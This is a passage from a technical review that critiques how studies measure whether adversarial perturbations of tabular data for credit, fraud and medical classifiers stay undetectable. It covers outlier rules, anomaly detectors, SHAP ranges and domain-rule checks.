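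DeepFool had the lowest deviation on all five datasets with the support vector classifier. With the other two models, the Carlini-Wagner attack had the lowest deviation in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset. The results for sensitivity were similar. For example, on the COMPAS data with logistic regression, sensitivity was 0.76 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 2.82 for the fast gradient sign method.

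He and colleagues conclude that the two fixed-budget attacks consistently deviate more and therefore tend to produce more records outside the distribution. Their results contradict the first claim. On logistic regression and the neural network, DeepFool deviated more than both fixed-budget attacks in seven of ten cases. On the Adult data with the neural network, its average deviation was 0.286, against 0.078 for the fast gradient sign method. One likely reason is that DeepFool switched categories, which the fixed-budget attacks could not do. In that experiment, it changed the recorded race in 648 of 6,513 records. The second claim would not follow even if the first were true, because a record can move a long way and still end up among clean ones.

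The published deviations also look too small for the formula. A Mahalanobis distance is at least as large as the biggest change in any one column, measured in standard deviations, and therefore at least as large as the average change. On Adult with logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method had a sensitivity of 2.49 over four numerical columns, an average of 0.62 per column. The deviation should therefore be at least 0.62, but the paper gives 0.0787. Some unexplained rescaling may be responsible. If it was the same for all attacks, comparisons between attacks on one dataset would still hold, but these figures can't be compared with a chi-square limit.

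### Outlier rates in TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench* comes closer to measuring where records end up. In the journal version, He and colleagues define deviation as a record's distance from the average of the data and call the record an outlier if its squared distance exceeds the chi-square limit. In the 2025 preprint, they apply the same rule by comparing the unsquared distance with the square root of the limit.

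Even in the journal version, the formula for the outlier rate contains the original record instead of the average. The results suggest that this is a misprint. On Adult with a neural network, the Carlini-Wagner attack moved the records by a mean distance that rounds to 0.0000, yet 16 per cent of them were outliers. Records that have hardly moved can only be outliers if the distance is measured from the average of the data.

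The benchmark covers 11 datasets, three of which include categorical columns, and four models, which are logistic regression and three kinds of neural network. It runs five attacks on each combination of dataset and model. The fast gradient sign method, PGD and the closely related basic iterative method limit the largest change to any column (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack try to keep the straight-line distance (the $\ell_2$ norm) small. Random noise served as a control.

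The two families had very different outlier rates. On a dataset of white wines, 98 to 100 per cent of the records from the $\ell_\infty$ attacks were outliers, compared with 30 to 73 per cent of those from the $\ell_2$ attacks. The appendix gives these ranges across the four models for five other datasets:

| Data | Three $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
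| Adult (incomes) | 39–100% | 14–16% | 20–57% | 20–23% |
| Electricity (prices) | 64–100% | 2–10% | 12–39% | 93–94% |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 99–100% | 6–9% | 24–51% | 77–79% |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 100% | 22–25% | 12–15% | 100% |
| jm1 (software defects) | 100% | 16–78% | 52–83% | 100% |

The main text and the appendix do not always agree. According to the main text, the $\ell_\infty$ attacks turned nearly all Adult records into outliers on every model, but the appendix lists outlier rates of 73 per cent for two of these attacks on the simplest neural network and 39 per cent for PGD.

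The breast cancer data were an exception to this contrast, since even the $\ell_2$ attacks produced 67 to 93 per cent outliers. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the records are tightly clustered. Strong correlations may also explain it, because several columns measure nearly the same thing, such as the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus. If two columns have a correlation of 0.99, a record at the centre crosses the outlier limit for two columns when its two values each move just 0.18 standard deviations in opposite directions.

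### Clean records that fail the rule

The benchmark does not include an outlier rate for clean records, but the attacks that changed almost nothing provide a rough substitute. On Adult, 16 per cent of the records that the Carlini-Wagner attack barely changed were flagged as outliers. Where attacks made similarly small changes, the rate was 15.5 per cent on the software data and 6.3 per cent on COMPAS. The benchmark does not give its significance level, but if it is the usual 5 per cent, the rule flags about three times as many clean records as it should on two of these three datasets. Skewed columns or rare categories could cause this.

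This baseline changes the meaning of some results. DeepFool fooled one of the neural networks, FT-Transformer, on 97.5 per cent of Adult records, and 19.9 per cent of the perturbed records were outliers. If the rule also flags 16 per cent of clean records, it hardly distinguishes perturbed records from clean ones.

The baseline also explains why the Carlini-Wagner attack looks so well concealed on Adult. Its success rate there was only 20 to 31 per cent, while the models misclassified 17 to 20 per cent of records without any attack. On the software data with logistic regression, the reported success rate was 19.25 per cent, which equals the model's error rate on clean records (its accuracy was 80.75 per cent). The attack had no measurable effect there, and the reported successes were the model's ordinary errors.

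Even a record well inside the limit can be impossible. For instance, the two-year change that contradicted a defendant's age group is only a fraction of a standard deviation. In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues describe the output of standard attacks as "statistically likely yet semantically inconsistent". The benchmark's outlier rates suggest that "statistically likely" fits DeepFool's output better than that of the $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

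### The size of the attack

He and colleagues attribute the contrast between the families to the norms, but the attacks also made changes of very different sizes. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are designed to change a record no more than necessary. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks could change each column by up to 0.3, or 30 per cent of its range, because this budget was most often the best setting across all the experiments.

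For the Higgs data, the best setting was 0.07. At 0.3, the fast gradient sign method moved records 70 to 90 times as far as DeepFool, yet it fooled three of the four models less often. An outlier rate of 100 per cent is unsurprising after changes that large, and it gives little indication of what the method would produce with a budget suited to the data. A fairer comparison would set each attack to the same success rate before comparing outlier rates.

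The size of a change only partly explains whether a record becomes an outlier, though. On Adult, random noise moved records by an average of 0.72, while the fast gradient sign method moved them by about 0.63 on the three neural networks. Yet the attack produced 73 to 100 per cent outliers, compared with 20 to 23 per cent for the noise, which is not far above the apparent clean rate. The noise was spread over 105 encoded columns, most of them zeros and ones for categories, whereas nearly all the attack's changes were in the six numerical columns, where its sensitivity was about 13 times that of the noise.

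The benchmark also combines four measures (the distance moved, the share of columns changed, the outlier rate and the sensitivity) into one imperceptibility score, in which lower is better. The score is their harmonic mean, an average that small values dominate. Because low values are good here, a very good result on one measure can hide a very bad result on another. In the preprint, He and colleagues say that the harmonic mean gives a weakness in any one measure a noticeable effect, but that would require high values to be good.

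This happened on Adult with TabTransformer, another of the neural networks. The basic iterative method turned 99.9 per cent of records into outliers and scored 0.043, slightly better than random noise, which produced 23 per cent outliers and scored 0.045. The iterative method did better because it changed only 5 per cent of the encoded columns. The benchmark's overall ranking relies on this score and puts DeepFool first, although DeepFool's low outlier rates on several datasets also support that position.

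### Counting only successes that stay inside the limit

An attack that fools the model but produces obvious outliers is of little use to an attacker, and neither is one that produces ordinary records but fools nobody. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, therefore propose the In-Distribution Success Rate (IDSR), which combines the attack success rate (ASR) with the outlier rate $O_r$:

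$$IDSR = ASR \times (1-O_r)$$

They used it to evaluate a new attack based on a variational autoencoder. This neural network condenses each record into a short code, here of 8 or 16 numbers, and rebuilds the record from it. The attack changes the code instead of the record, which is meant to make the rebuilt record resemble the training data. The outlier rate is based on the Mahalanobis distance between the changed code and the average code of the training data.

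They compared the new attack with two ordinary attacks on the columns, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and with two other attacks on codes, adapted from image research. One of the two adapted attacks, DeltaZ, works only with two classes. The comparison covered six datasets and three models. The results below are for a neural network, with 500 test records per dataset. The phishing data describes websites, some of which are fraudulent.

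| Data | Attack | Success rate | Outlier rate | IDSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Fast gradient sign | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Adult | DeltaZ | 73.4% | 31.9% | 50.0% |
| Adult | New attack | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | Fast gradient sign | 94.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Phishing | DeltaZ | 82.6% | 3.6% | 79.6% |
| Phishing | New attack | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| Electricity | Fast gradient sign | 59.6% | 0.0% | 59.6% |
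| Electricity | DeltaZ | 65.8% | 1.8% | 64.6% |
| Electricity | New attack | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |

Ranking attacks by the combined rate, IDSR, can reverse their order by success rate. On Adult, the fast gradient sign method has by far the highest success rate of the three but the lowest IDSR. The new attack does best on the phishing and electricity data, but DeltaZ does better on Adult. He and colleagues consider the new attack the most consistent of the attacks that work on codes, and its IDSR ranked first or second among them for every combination of dataset and model.

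Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of records that are not outliers does not always give the share that both fool the model and stay inside the limit. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 records and 50 of the 100 are outliers. The product is 25 per cent, but the true share is zero if the successful records are exactly the outliers, and 50 per cent if they are exactly the other 50. The product is correct only if success and outlier status are independent, or if the outlier rate is calculated over successful records alone.

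The paper's formula calculates the outlier rate over all records, which would make the product unreliable. The published rates were calculated differently, because with 500 records every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2, and neither 31.9 nor 16.5 is. Both fit a calculation over only the records where the attack succeeded. DeltaZ succeeded on 367 Adult records, and 117 of those is 31.9 per cent. The new attack succeeded on 255, and 42 of those is 16.5 per cent. The published IDSR is therefore the intended share, despite the formula.

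Outlier rates calculated this way can be based on very few records. DeltaZ has an outlier rate of 0.0 per cent on Adult with TabTransformer, but it succeeded on only 19 records. The attacks also succeed on different records, which may explain part of the difference between their outlier rates.

### A limit on the wrong scale

A more serious problem is that the paper's outlier rule, as printed, compares the unsquared distance with the chi-square limit, which applies to the squared distance. With codes of 16 numbers, the limit is 26.3 for the squared distance and so 5.13 for the distance itself. The printed rule therefore flags a record only if its code lies more than five times as far from the centre as the correct rule requires. If the codes of clean records are normally distributed, the correct rule flags 5 per cent of them and the printed rule flags practically none.

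This could be a misprint, since *TabAttackBench*, by some of the same authors, puts both quantities on the same scale. The published figures are inconclusive, but some of them fit the printed rule better. On the electricity data, neither the fast gradient sign method nor PGD produced any outliers on any of the three models, although each run had between 273 and 313 successful attacks. Under the correct rule, even unaltered records should have produced about 14 outliers per run. But the correct rule could also give zero if the codes of electricity records are distributed more compactly than a bell curve, or if the attacks succeeded mainly on records near the centre.

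If the printed rule produced the figures, every outlier rate in the table is a lower bound, and the IDSR is too high wherever the correct limit would flag more records. The 78.2 per cent for the fast gradient sign method on Adult would then count only codes extremely far from the clean data. Under the correct limit, the 16.5 per cent for the new attack could rise a little or a lot, depending on how many of its codes lie between the two limits.

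### Measuring in a space that the attacker chose

Even with the right limit, the comparison would favour attacks on codes over the fast gradient sign method and PGD, because the same autoencoder produced the new attack and supplied the codes for scoring it. The new attack limits how far it moves the code, which also keeps down the distance that the outlier rule measures.

The score also measures the changed code rather than the rebuilt record, which is what a bank would see. On the German loan data, the autoencoder rebuilt only 74 per cent of the category entries correctly, so about three of the 11 categorical entries in each record would be wrong before the attack changed anything. The outlier rate for the new attack on the neural network was still 0.0 per cent (from about 14 successes), because errors in rebuilding a record do not affect its code. He and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000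 loan records are too few to train the autoencoder properly. The problem is much smaller on Adult, where the autoencoder rebuilt nearly 99 per cent of the category entries correctly.

Measuring distance in codes can also hide changes made by other attacks. *TabAttackBench* measures distance in the columns themselves, and it found that the fast gradient sign method turned 78 per cent of electricity records into outliers on a comparable neural network. The figure was zero in the study that used codes. The two studies scaled the columns differently and used different budgets, so the attacks were not equally large. Still, an autoencoder learns to keep the information needed to rebuild clean records, so it may give a strange record an ordinary code.

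It would be fairer to measure the rebuilt records in a space that none of the attacks used, such as the original columns or the codes of a second autoencoder trained on other clean records. An independent anomaly detector could also be used. Measuring clean records that the first autoencoder rebuilt without an attack would show how much of the distance comes from rebuilding alone.

He and colleagues also support their claim with a plot made by t-SNE, a method for drawing data with many columns in two dimensions. Blue dots show the codes of original records and green dots show those of perturbed records. According to the caption, "near-perfect overlap confirms distributional consistency". This relies on judgement by eye, which statistical measures were supposed to replace. t-SNE tries to keep close neighbours together, but it can distort larger distances and the density of the dots, so overlap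 in the plot does not measure overlap in the data. The perturbed codes are also slightly shifted copies of the originals, so many green dots would land beside blue ones even if every shift had gone in the same direction, which would be suspicious.

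## Anomaly detectors trained on clean records

The Mahalanobis distance works badly when clean records form separate groups or contain rare categories. An anomaly detector learns what clean records look like without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Itzhakev and colleagues ran the main experiment with such detectors on perturbed tables, using an isolation forest and an autoencoder.

### Isolation forests

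An isolation forest flags records that are easy to separate from the rest. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008). It grows many random trees, each in four steps:

1. Pick a random column from those in which the records still differ.
2. Pick a random value between the lowest and highest in that column.
3. Split the records into those at or below the value and those above it.
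4. Repeat within each group until every record is alone or identical to the others in its group.

The depth of a record is the number of splits it passes through before the tree ends. If $\bar h(x)$ is the average depth of record $x$ over all the trees, its anomaly score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

where $c(n)$ depends only on the number of records $n$ used to grow a tree. The fewer splits a record takes, the closer its score is to 1.

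For a single column, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the average depth exactly. It depends only on the gaps between neighbouring values:

$$\bar h(x) = \sum_{g} \frac{w_g}{r_g}$$

Here $w_g$ is the width of gap $g$, and $r_g$ is the distance from the record to the far end of that gap.

Among five loans of 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 10,000 marks, the largest takes 1.2 splits on average to isolate, and the loan of 2,000 marks takes 3.4.

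Isolating a record in a gap between two groups takes a split on each side, while isolating a record at the edge may take only one. Zheng and colleagues show that an isolation forest is less sensitive to records in such gaps than a detector based on the distance to the nearest neighbours. An isolation forest can still do better than the Mahalanobis distance, which was zero for the 36-month loan between two groups of loans in an earlier example. If the groups are five loans of 10 to 14 months and five of 58 to 62 months, the 36-month loan takes only 2.3 splits on average to isolate, against at least about 3.5 for every other loan.

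However, splitting on one column at a time can hide a contradiction between columns. In the earlier example, half the clean applicants have a job and a salary, and half have neither. After one split on either column, each group contains only identical records, so the tree stops splitting. A perturbed record with a job but no salary also reaches one of these equal-sized groups after one split, so it gets the same score as a clean record.

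### Autoencoders

An autoencoder can also score records by how well it rebuilds them from their codes. If it has learned only from clean records, it should rebuild clean records well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the record $x$ and the rebuilt version $\hat x$ over its $d$ columns:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2$$

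In the employment example, a code of one number is enough, because job and salary always agree in the clean data. A network can average the two columns and output that average for both, which reproduces every clean record exactly. It turns a record with a job but no salary, written as (1, 0), into (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.25. The autoencoder therefore detects the contradiction that the isolation forest misses.

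The same network would miss some extreme records. If its two columns were loan amount and term, measured in standard deviations and always equal in the clean data, it would perfectly rebuild a loan 50 standard deviations above average in both. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that linear autoencoders have this weakness and found it in more flexible ones too. In artificial two-column tables, some autoencoders almost perfectly rebuilt records far outside the training data, and others did the same for records between two groups.

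Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. It reconstructed an artificial image that resembled none of these digits with an error of 0.014, far below the lowest error for any training image, 8.47. Whether this happened depended on the random starting point of training, so an autoencoder that works well in one test may fail on other anomalies.

### Why the threshold matters

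Both detectors score each record, and the analyst has to choose a threshold above which to flag a record. A common method is to set the threshold so that only a chosen share of held-out clean records score above it, which fixes the false positive rate in advance.

Suppose a detector's scores for clean records follow a bell curve, and its scores for perturbed records follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the detector flags 64 per cent of the perturbed records. At 1 per cent it flags 37 per cent, and at 0.07 per cent only 12 per cent. Only the false positive rate has changed, so a detection rate published without it is very weak evidence of how well the attack is concealed. When Tajalli and colleagues tried DBSCAN, a clustering method, on their table of incomes, it flagged 14,204 of 25,528 unaltered records, so it would be useless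 whatever its detection rate.

### One detector for each class

Itzhakev and colleagues argue that a detector should compare a record with clean records of the class the model assigns to it. They call this Class-Specific Anomaly Detection (CSAD). A lender, for example, would train one detector on clean approved applications and another on clean rejected ones. If the model approved an application, only the first detector would check it.

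Suppose 40 per cent of all applicants have an overdrawn account, but only 2 per cent of approved applicants do. An attack changes the amount and term of a rejected application until the model approves it, but leaves the account overdrawn. The altered record still looks ordinary compared with all applications, but unusual compared with approved ones.

Training a separate detector for each class requires enough clean records in every class. It can also produce more false alarms than expected from a test on clean data, because the model misclassifies some clean records. If the model wrongly approves a genuine application, the detector for approved applications checks it and may flag it as altered. A test therefore gives a realistic false positive rate only if it sends each clean record to the detector for its predicted class, not its true one.

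### How Itzhakev and colleagues tested it

The experiment used three datasets:

| Data | Records | Columns | Columns an attack could change | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 4,971 | 115 | 109 | whether a user is hateful |
| Intensive-care patients | 83,978 | 74 | 45 | whether a patient dies |
| Video broadcasts | 54,825 | 23 | 9 | high or low resolution |

The four models were gradient boosting, XGBoost, LightGBM and a random forest, all ensembles of decision trees. Two of the seven attacks, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump, query the model repeatedly while adjusting a record. The other five are transferred attacks, which prepare the record on a substitute neural network and then try it once on the real model. One of these picks columns at random, and the other four pick the columns that matter most to a tree-based model.

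Several choices make the results more reliable. Itzhakev and colleagues attacked only records that the models had classified correctly, 182 from the Twitter data and 1,000 from each of the other datasets, and scored only the successful attacks. They also forced changed values into valid ranges and formats, so stray decimals could not reveal that a record had been altered. On the intensive-care data, they used regression models to update four columns that depend on others.

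The autoencoder's threshold was the average error on clean validation records plus two standard deviations. This gave false positive rates between 0.07 and 4.99 per cent, depending on the dataset and class, and the isolation forest was set to the same rates. A hospital or bank should expect more false alarms than this, because the study first removed outliers from the data. The intensive-care models also classified only 77 to 80 per cent of test records correctly, so more than a fifth of clean records could go to the wrong class's detector. The published rates may not include the extra false alarms this would cause.

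### What the detectors caught

The table shows the share of successful perturbed records that each detector flagged. Each range covers the four models. In the rows for important columns, it also covers the four attacks that use those columns.

| Data | Attack | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Boundary | 100% | 50% |
| Twitter | HopSkipJump | about 50% or less | about 50% or less |
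| Twitter | Transferred, random columns | 14–29% | about 20–40% |
| Twitter | Transferred, important columns | up to 20% | up to 25% |
| Intensive care | Boundary | 95–97% | 50–78% |
| Intensive care | HopSkipJump | about 20–30% | rarely above 15% |
| Intensive care | Transferred, random columns | 50–65% | low |
| Intensive care | Transferred, important columns | below 30% | below 30% |
| Video | Boundary | up to about 25% | lower |
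| Video | HopSkipJump | slightly lower than boundary | lower |
| Video | Transferred, all five | close to 0% | close to 0% |

The isolation forest did better overall, particularly against the boundary attack. Some of the Twitter figures are based on very few records. The transferred attack on random columns succeeded on only 5 to 25 of the 182 records, depending on the model. The autoencoder scored 50 per cent against the boundary attack, but it flagged records from only one of the two classes.

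The low detection rates on the video data may reflect the detector's threshold and design rather than how clean the perturbed records looked. The false positive rates were the lowest in the study, 0.07 per cent for one class and 1.45 per cent for the other, and a strict threshold also lowers the detection rate. The autoencoder had a middle layer of 64 units for only 23 columns, so it could in principle have copied any record without condensing it. Even a strange record would then have a small error. Bouman and Heskes cite research showing that a sufficiently narrow middle layer prevents such copying.

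A stronger detector may still catch records that pass an isolation forest and a simple autoencoder. According to *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026), isolation forests remain competitive on tables, but most of the best-performing recent methods use neural networks trained for the task.

Running the original records through the same detectors would be a useful control. If the detector for approved applications flags 40 per cent of unaltered rejected applications, a detection rate of 40 per cent after an attack may reflect only the difference between the classes. The near-zero detection rates for transferred attacks on the video data suggest the opposite problem. The detector for one class accepted nearly all the altered records from the other, so using a separate detector for each class gave little protection there.

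### Detection and the size of the change

On the Twitter data, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump changed about 103 columns per record, while the transferred attacks changed about seven. It is no surprise that a record with nearly every column altered stands out. But HopSkipJump changed as many columns as the boundary attack, and the isolation forest caught only half as many of its records or fewer. (HopSkipJump also sent the model about 120,000 queries per record, which a log would show.)

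The straight-line distance between the original and the perturbed record predicts detection no better. On the video data, this distance did not differ significantly between the boundary attack and the transferred attacks, yet the isolation forest flagged up to a quarter of the boundary attack's records and almost none of the others. On the Twitter data, HopSkipJump typically moved records less far than most transferred attacks did, according to the description of the plots, but the detectors caught more of its records. The summary of the significance tests contradicts this description by reporting larger distances for both query-based attacks. The video results alone are enough to support the conclusion of Itzhakev and colleagues that a small distance does not make a perturbation hard to detect.

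### Signs from the model under attack

A perturbed record may look ordinary but cause the model to reach its prediction in an unusual way. Biczyk and Wawrowski (2023), in *Towards automated detection of adversarial attacks on tabular data*, looked for signs of this in 22 public datasets. They attacked three kinds of model with HopSkipJump and two other methods. For each record, they used an approximate copy of the model to find similar training records, then calculated eight diagnostics, such as the prediction's uncertainty and its agreement with the classes of those similar records.

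KS tests found a difference between the diagnostics before and after the attack in 88 per cent of cases for HopSkipJump and in about 80 per cent for each of the other two attacks. Uncertainty was the most sensitive diagnostic, differing in 95 per cent of cases. A Wilcoxon test, which compares each altered record with its original, found differences in about 95 per cent of cases for every attack.

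These figures measure changes in whole batches, not the detection of individual records. Biczyk and Wawrowski compared perturbed records with their originals but did not compare two clean batches, so the results do not show how often the tests would raise a false alarm. Some diagnostics also use a record's true class, which a lender does not know when an application arrives. The attacks were also drastic, reducing median balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, from above 0.8 to about 0.2 or less.

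Itzhakev and colleagues apply the idea to single records using SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the columns. Suppose a model predicts an average default risk of 30 per cent, but 55 per cent for one applicant. The SHAP values might be +18 points for an overdrawn account, +10 for the loan amount and −3 for age, which add up to the 25-point difference.

For each column and class, they recorded the lowest and highest SHAP values among clean training records. They flagged a perturbed record if at least one of its SHAP values fell outside the range for its predicted class. The results varied widely:

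- On the Twitter data, the rule flagged between 22 and 100 per cent of perturbed records, depending on the attack and the model.
- On the intensive-care data, it flagged at most 29 per cent, and usually less than 7 per cent.
- On the video data, it flagged between 0 and 90.3 per cent. For one transferred attack, the rate was 79 per cent against the random forest but 1 per cent against LightGBM.

The SHAP rule sometimes caught records that the other detectors missed. The 90.3 per cent came from a transferred attack on the gradient boosting model, and the isolation forest and autoencoder caught almost none of the records from such attacks on the video data. On the Twitter data, however, the isolation forest caught every record from the boundary attack on XGBoost, while the SHAP rule flagged only 26.4 per cent.

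### The trouble with a minimum and a maximum

A range set by the lowest and highest clean values depends on just two records. One unusual clean applicant can widen it enough to hide many perturbed ones. The range also tends to widen as the clean sample grows, so a perturbed record that falls outside it in a small dataset may fall inside it in a large one.

Itzhakev and colleagues give no false positive rate for the SHAP rule, but it can be roughly estimated. If a column has no repeated values, the chance that a new clean record falls outside the range of $n$ earlier ones is $2/(n+1)$. The Twitter training data contained about 408 different hateful users, so the chance is about 0.5 per cent per column. With 115 independent columns, a new clean record would have a 43 per cent chance of falling outside at least one range.

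The true rate is probably lower, because columns overlap in what they measure and SHAP values from decision trees often repeat. Still, the 26.4 per cent detection rate on the Twitter data might be no higher than the rate at which clean hateful users are flagged. The video data had only 23 columns and thousands of clean records in each class. The same calculation gives a false positive rate below 1 per cent for that data, so its 90.3 per cent detection rate is much more likely to reflect the attack.

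### Do class-specific detectors catch more?

Itzhakev and colleagues conclude that class-specific detection clearly outperforms comparison with all clean records, but they tested this only for the SHAP ranges. They did not compare class-specific isolation forests or autoencoders with versions fitted to all classes together, so the experiment does not show whether the class-specific approach improved either detector.

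On the same perturbed records, SHAP ranges computed separately for each class often flagged more than twice as many records as ranges computed for all classes together. For attacks on the random forest with the video data, the class-specific ranges flagged 66.6 per cent of the boundary attack's records and 87.6 per cent of HopSkipJump's, while the combined ranges flagged none.

But this comparison favours the class-specific approach by construction. The range from the lowest to the highest value among all clean records always contains the range for each class. The narrower class-specific ranges therefore flag at least as many records, both perturbed and clean. Without false positive rates, the higher detection rates do not show that class-specific ranges are better at distinguishing perturbed records from clean ones.

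The published results also conflict with this logic. In 9 of the 84 combinations of dataset, model and attack, the wider range flagged more records than the narrower one, in one case 17 per cent against none. That should be impossible, so the ranges or the records must differ from those described. The significance tests also have errors. For one attack on the intensive-care data, both approaches flagged 3.3 per cent of about 490 records, yet the appendix gives a p-value of about $10^{-29}$ for the difference.

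The overdrawn account shows why it is still plausible to judge a record by its predicted class, but this experiment is weak evidence for doing so. A fair test would fit one isolation forest to all clean records and a separate one to each class. It would then sort clean records by predicted class, set both approaches to the same overall false positive rate on those records, and run them on the same perturbed records.

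## Checking whether the columns still fit together

Suppose a medical record gives a patient's height as 1.80 metres, weight as 81 kilograms and body mass index as 25.6. Each value is common, and plenty of patients have values close to all three. But body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, which here gives 25.0, so the record is impossible.

Statistical measures can easily miss this. The Mahalanobis distance treats relationships between columns as linear, and a linear approximation to this formula is off by half a point or more for many genuine patients. A two-sample test is unlikely to detect a few such records in a large batch, but recalculating the index finds all of them.

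Not every relationship between columns is as strict as this formula:

| Relationship | Example | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | A patient's birth comes before death | The record is impossible or contains an error |
| Learned rule | No applicant in the clean data has a salary without a job | The clean data contain no such record |
| Probabilistic dependence | People with higher incomes tend to take larger loans | The record is unusual |

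### Hard rules

Hard rules include ranges, sums, formulas and the order of dates. A loan's monthly instalment, for example, follows from the amount, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

$$\text{instalment} = \text{amount}\times\frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to test fraud and credit models, applies this rule to records from the American lender Lending Club. A loan of $10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the amount to $10,500 and leaves the instalment alone, both values are still ordinary, but the instalment is $16.61 too low for the new amount.

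If a rule is true and the clean data contain no errors, checking it produces no false alarms. Anomaly detectors come with no such guarantee. In practice, the analyst has to allow for rounding, and typing errors will trigger some alarms. The analyst also has to know what the columns mean. One of the card-fraud datasets in *FraudBench* replaces its original columns with mathematical mixtures of them, so Zeng and colleagues had no meaningful rules to check there.

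The check has to cover each record, because a summary can look right when most records are wrong. The Adult income data give each person's education twice, as one of 16 labels and as a number of years, and each label always goes with the same number. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) tested whether generators of artificial records preserve this pairing. TabTreeFormer produced exactly 16 different pairs of label and number, as in the real data, but 61.1 per cent of its 32,561 records paired a label with the wrong number. TabDiff produced 30 different pairs but mismatched only 0.19 per cent of records.

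### Rules learned from clean records

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so some researchers derive them from data. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) uses a method that starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that at least one clean record breaks.

In the employment example, the two yes/no columns give four candidate rules, each forbidding one combination of job and salary. The clean data includes applicants with both a job and a salary and applicants with neither, so the rules forbidding those two combinations are deleted. The two remaining rules forbid a job without a salary and a salary without a job, which are the contradictions that the column-by-column tests missed.

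A single mistyped record can delete a true rule. Conversely, a genuine combination missing from the clean data becomes forbidden, which causes false alarms later. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that their method cannot avoid this trade-off. Rules strict enough to reject every impossible record amount to memorising the clean data, and looser rules let some impossible records through.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses rules that may have a few exceptions in the clean data. The rules compare pairs of records, so they can express, for example, that two loans with the same amount, rate and term have the same instalments. The paper judges a set of rules by the share of bad records the rules reject (a detection rate) and the share of clean records they accept (100 per cent minus the false positive rate).

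On network traffic and phishing data, Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82 per cent of the records produced by standard attacks broke the learned rules. Enforcing the rules restored up to 34 per cent of a model's accuracy, and they concluded that such rules protect models. Ben-Tov and colleagues dispute this conclusion, having reached a success rate of 87.6 per cent with the same type of rules but a different attack, compared with at most 60 per cent in the earlier work. The share of impossible records therefore depends on the attack as well as on the data.

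### Counting only records that obey the rules

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of how well neural networks for tables withstand attacks, counts an attack as successful only if the altered data obey a set of rules. The rules specify which columns an attacker can change, the range and type of each column, and the relationships between columns. In the URL dataset of web addresses, for instance, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. The number of relationships varies from seven for a malware dataset with 24,222 columns to 360 for CTU, a network traffic dataset with 756 columns.

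An attack succeeds only if the model misclassifies the perturbed record and the record obeys all the rules. Otherwise, the benchmark restores the original record and counts it as correctly classified. This prevents impossible records from inflating the success rate, but it can also make a vulnerable model look safe. If an attack that ignores the rules fools a model on 80 of 100 records and all 80 are impossible, the model appears perfectly safe against that attack. Simonetto and colleagues found that, for models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignore the rules was unrelated to robustness to attacks that respect them.

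Zeng and colleagues measured the size of this effect on the Lending Club data. An attack that ignored the rules yielded an average of only 3.7 records that both changed the model's answer and obeyed every rule. With the same limit on the size of the changes, an attack that followed the rules throughout and changed only fields a borrower can influence yielded an average of 2,832.3, so the first attack's low count was due to its inefficiency rather than the model's strength.

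A possible record may still require changes that an attacker cannot make. On a dataset of online payments, keeping the categories valid raised the average from 0 to 93.7, but the average fell to 4.3 when the attack could alter only the fields a fraudster controls.

Silva and colleagues give unrealistic records less weight instead of rejecting them. For the attack that put huge numbers into yes/no columns, their adjustment reduces the misclassification rate from 81.8 to 0.12 per cent. But as they describe it, the penalty for an invalid category applies only if the record has also moved beyond a set distance, so an impossible record close to its original keeps its full weight. They also show that a poorly chosen attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In the worst case, their robustness score out of 100 was 73 with attacks that ignored the rules and 13 with attacks suited to tables.

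A rule check and a distribution test each catch records that the other misses. The 500 applicants who all report incomes just above the approval level may obey every rule, but a distribution test would easily find the spike in incomes. *TabularBench* includes no such test. It instead limits the straight-line distance from the original because, Simonetto and colleagues explain, nobody had compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility with human judgement or with each other.

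An evaluator who wants both checks should apply the rules first, then compare the records that pass with clean ones. The evaluator should also report how many records were rejected, because good concealment among those that pass means little if there are only 3.7 of them.

### Columns computed from earlier transactions

The bank calculates many of the columns in a fraud model from earlier payments, for example by counting how often a card was used in the last 24 hours. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, with about 250 calculated columns.

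In one of their examples, a card has spent 1,200 in the last hour, including 100 in the current payment. If an attack lowers the current payment to 50, the hourly total must fall to 1,150. Any daily total, weekly average or merchant total that includes the payment must fall too. Another column may use the weekly average to measure how unusual the amount is for this card, so it also needs recalculating. Later payments within the hour also include the changed amount in their totals.

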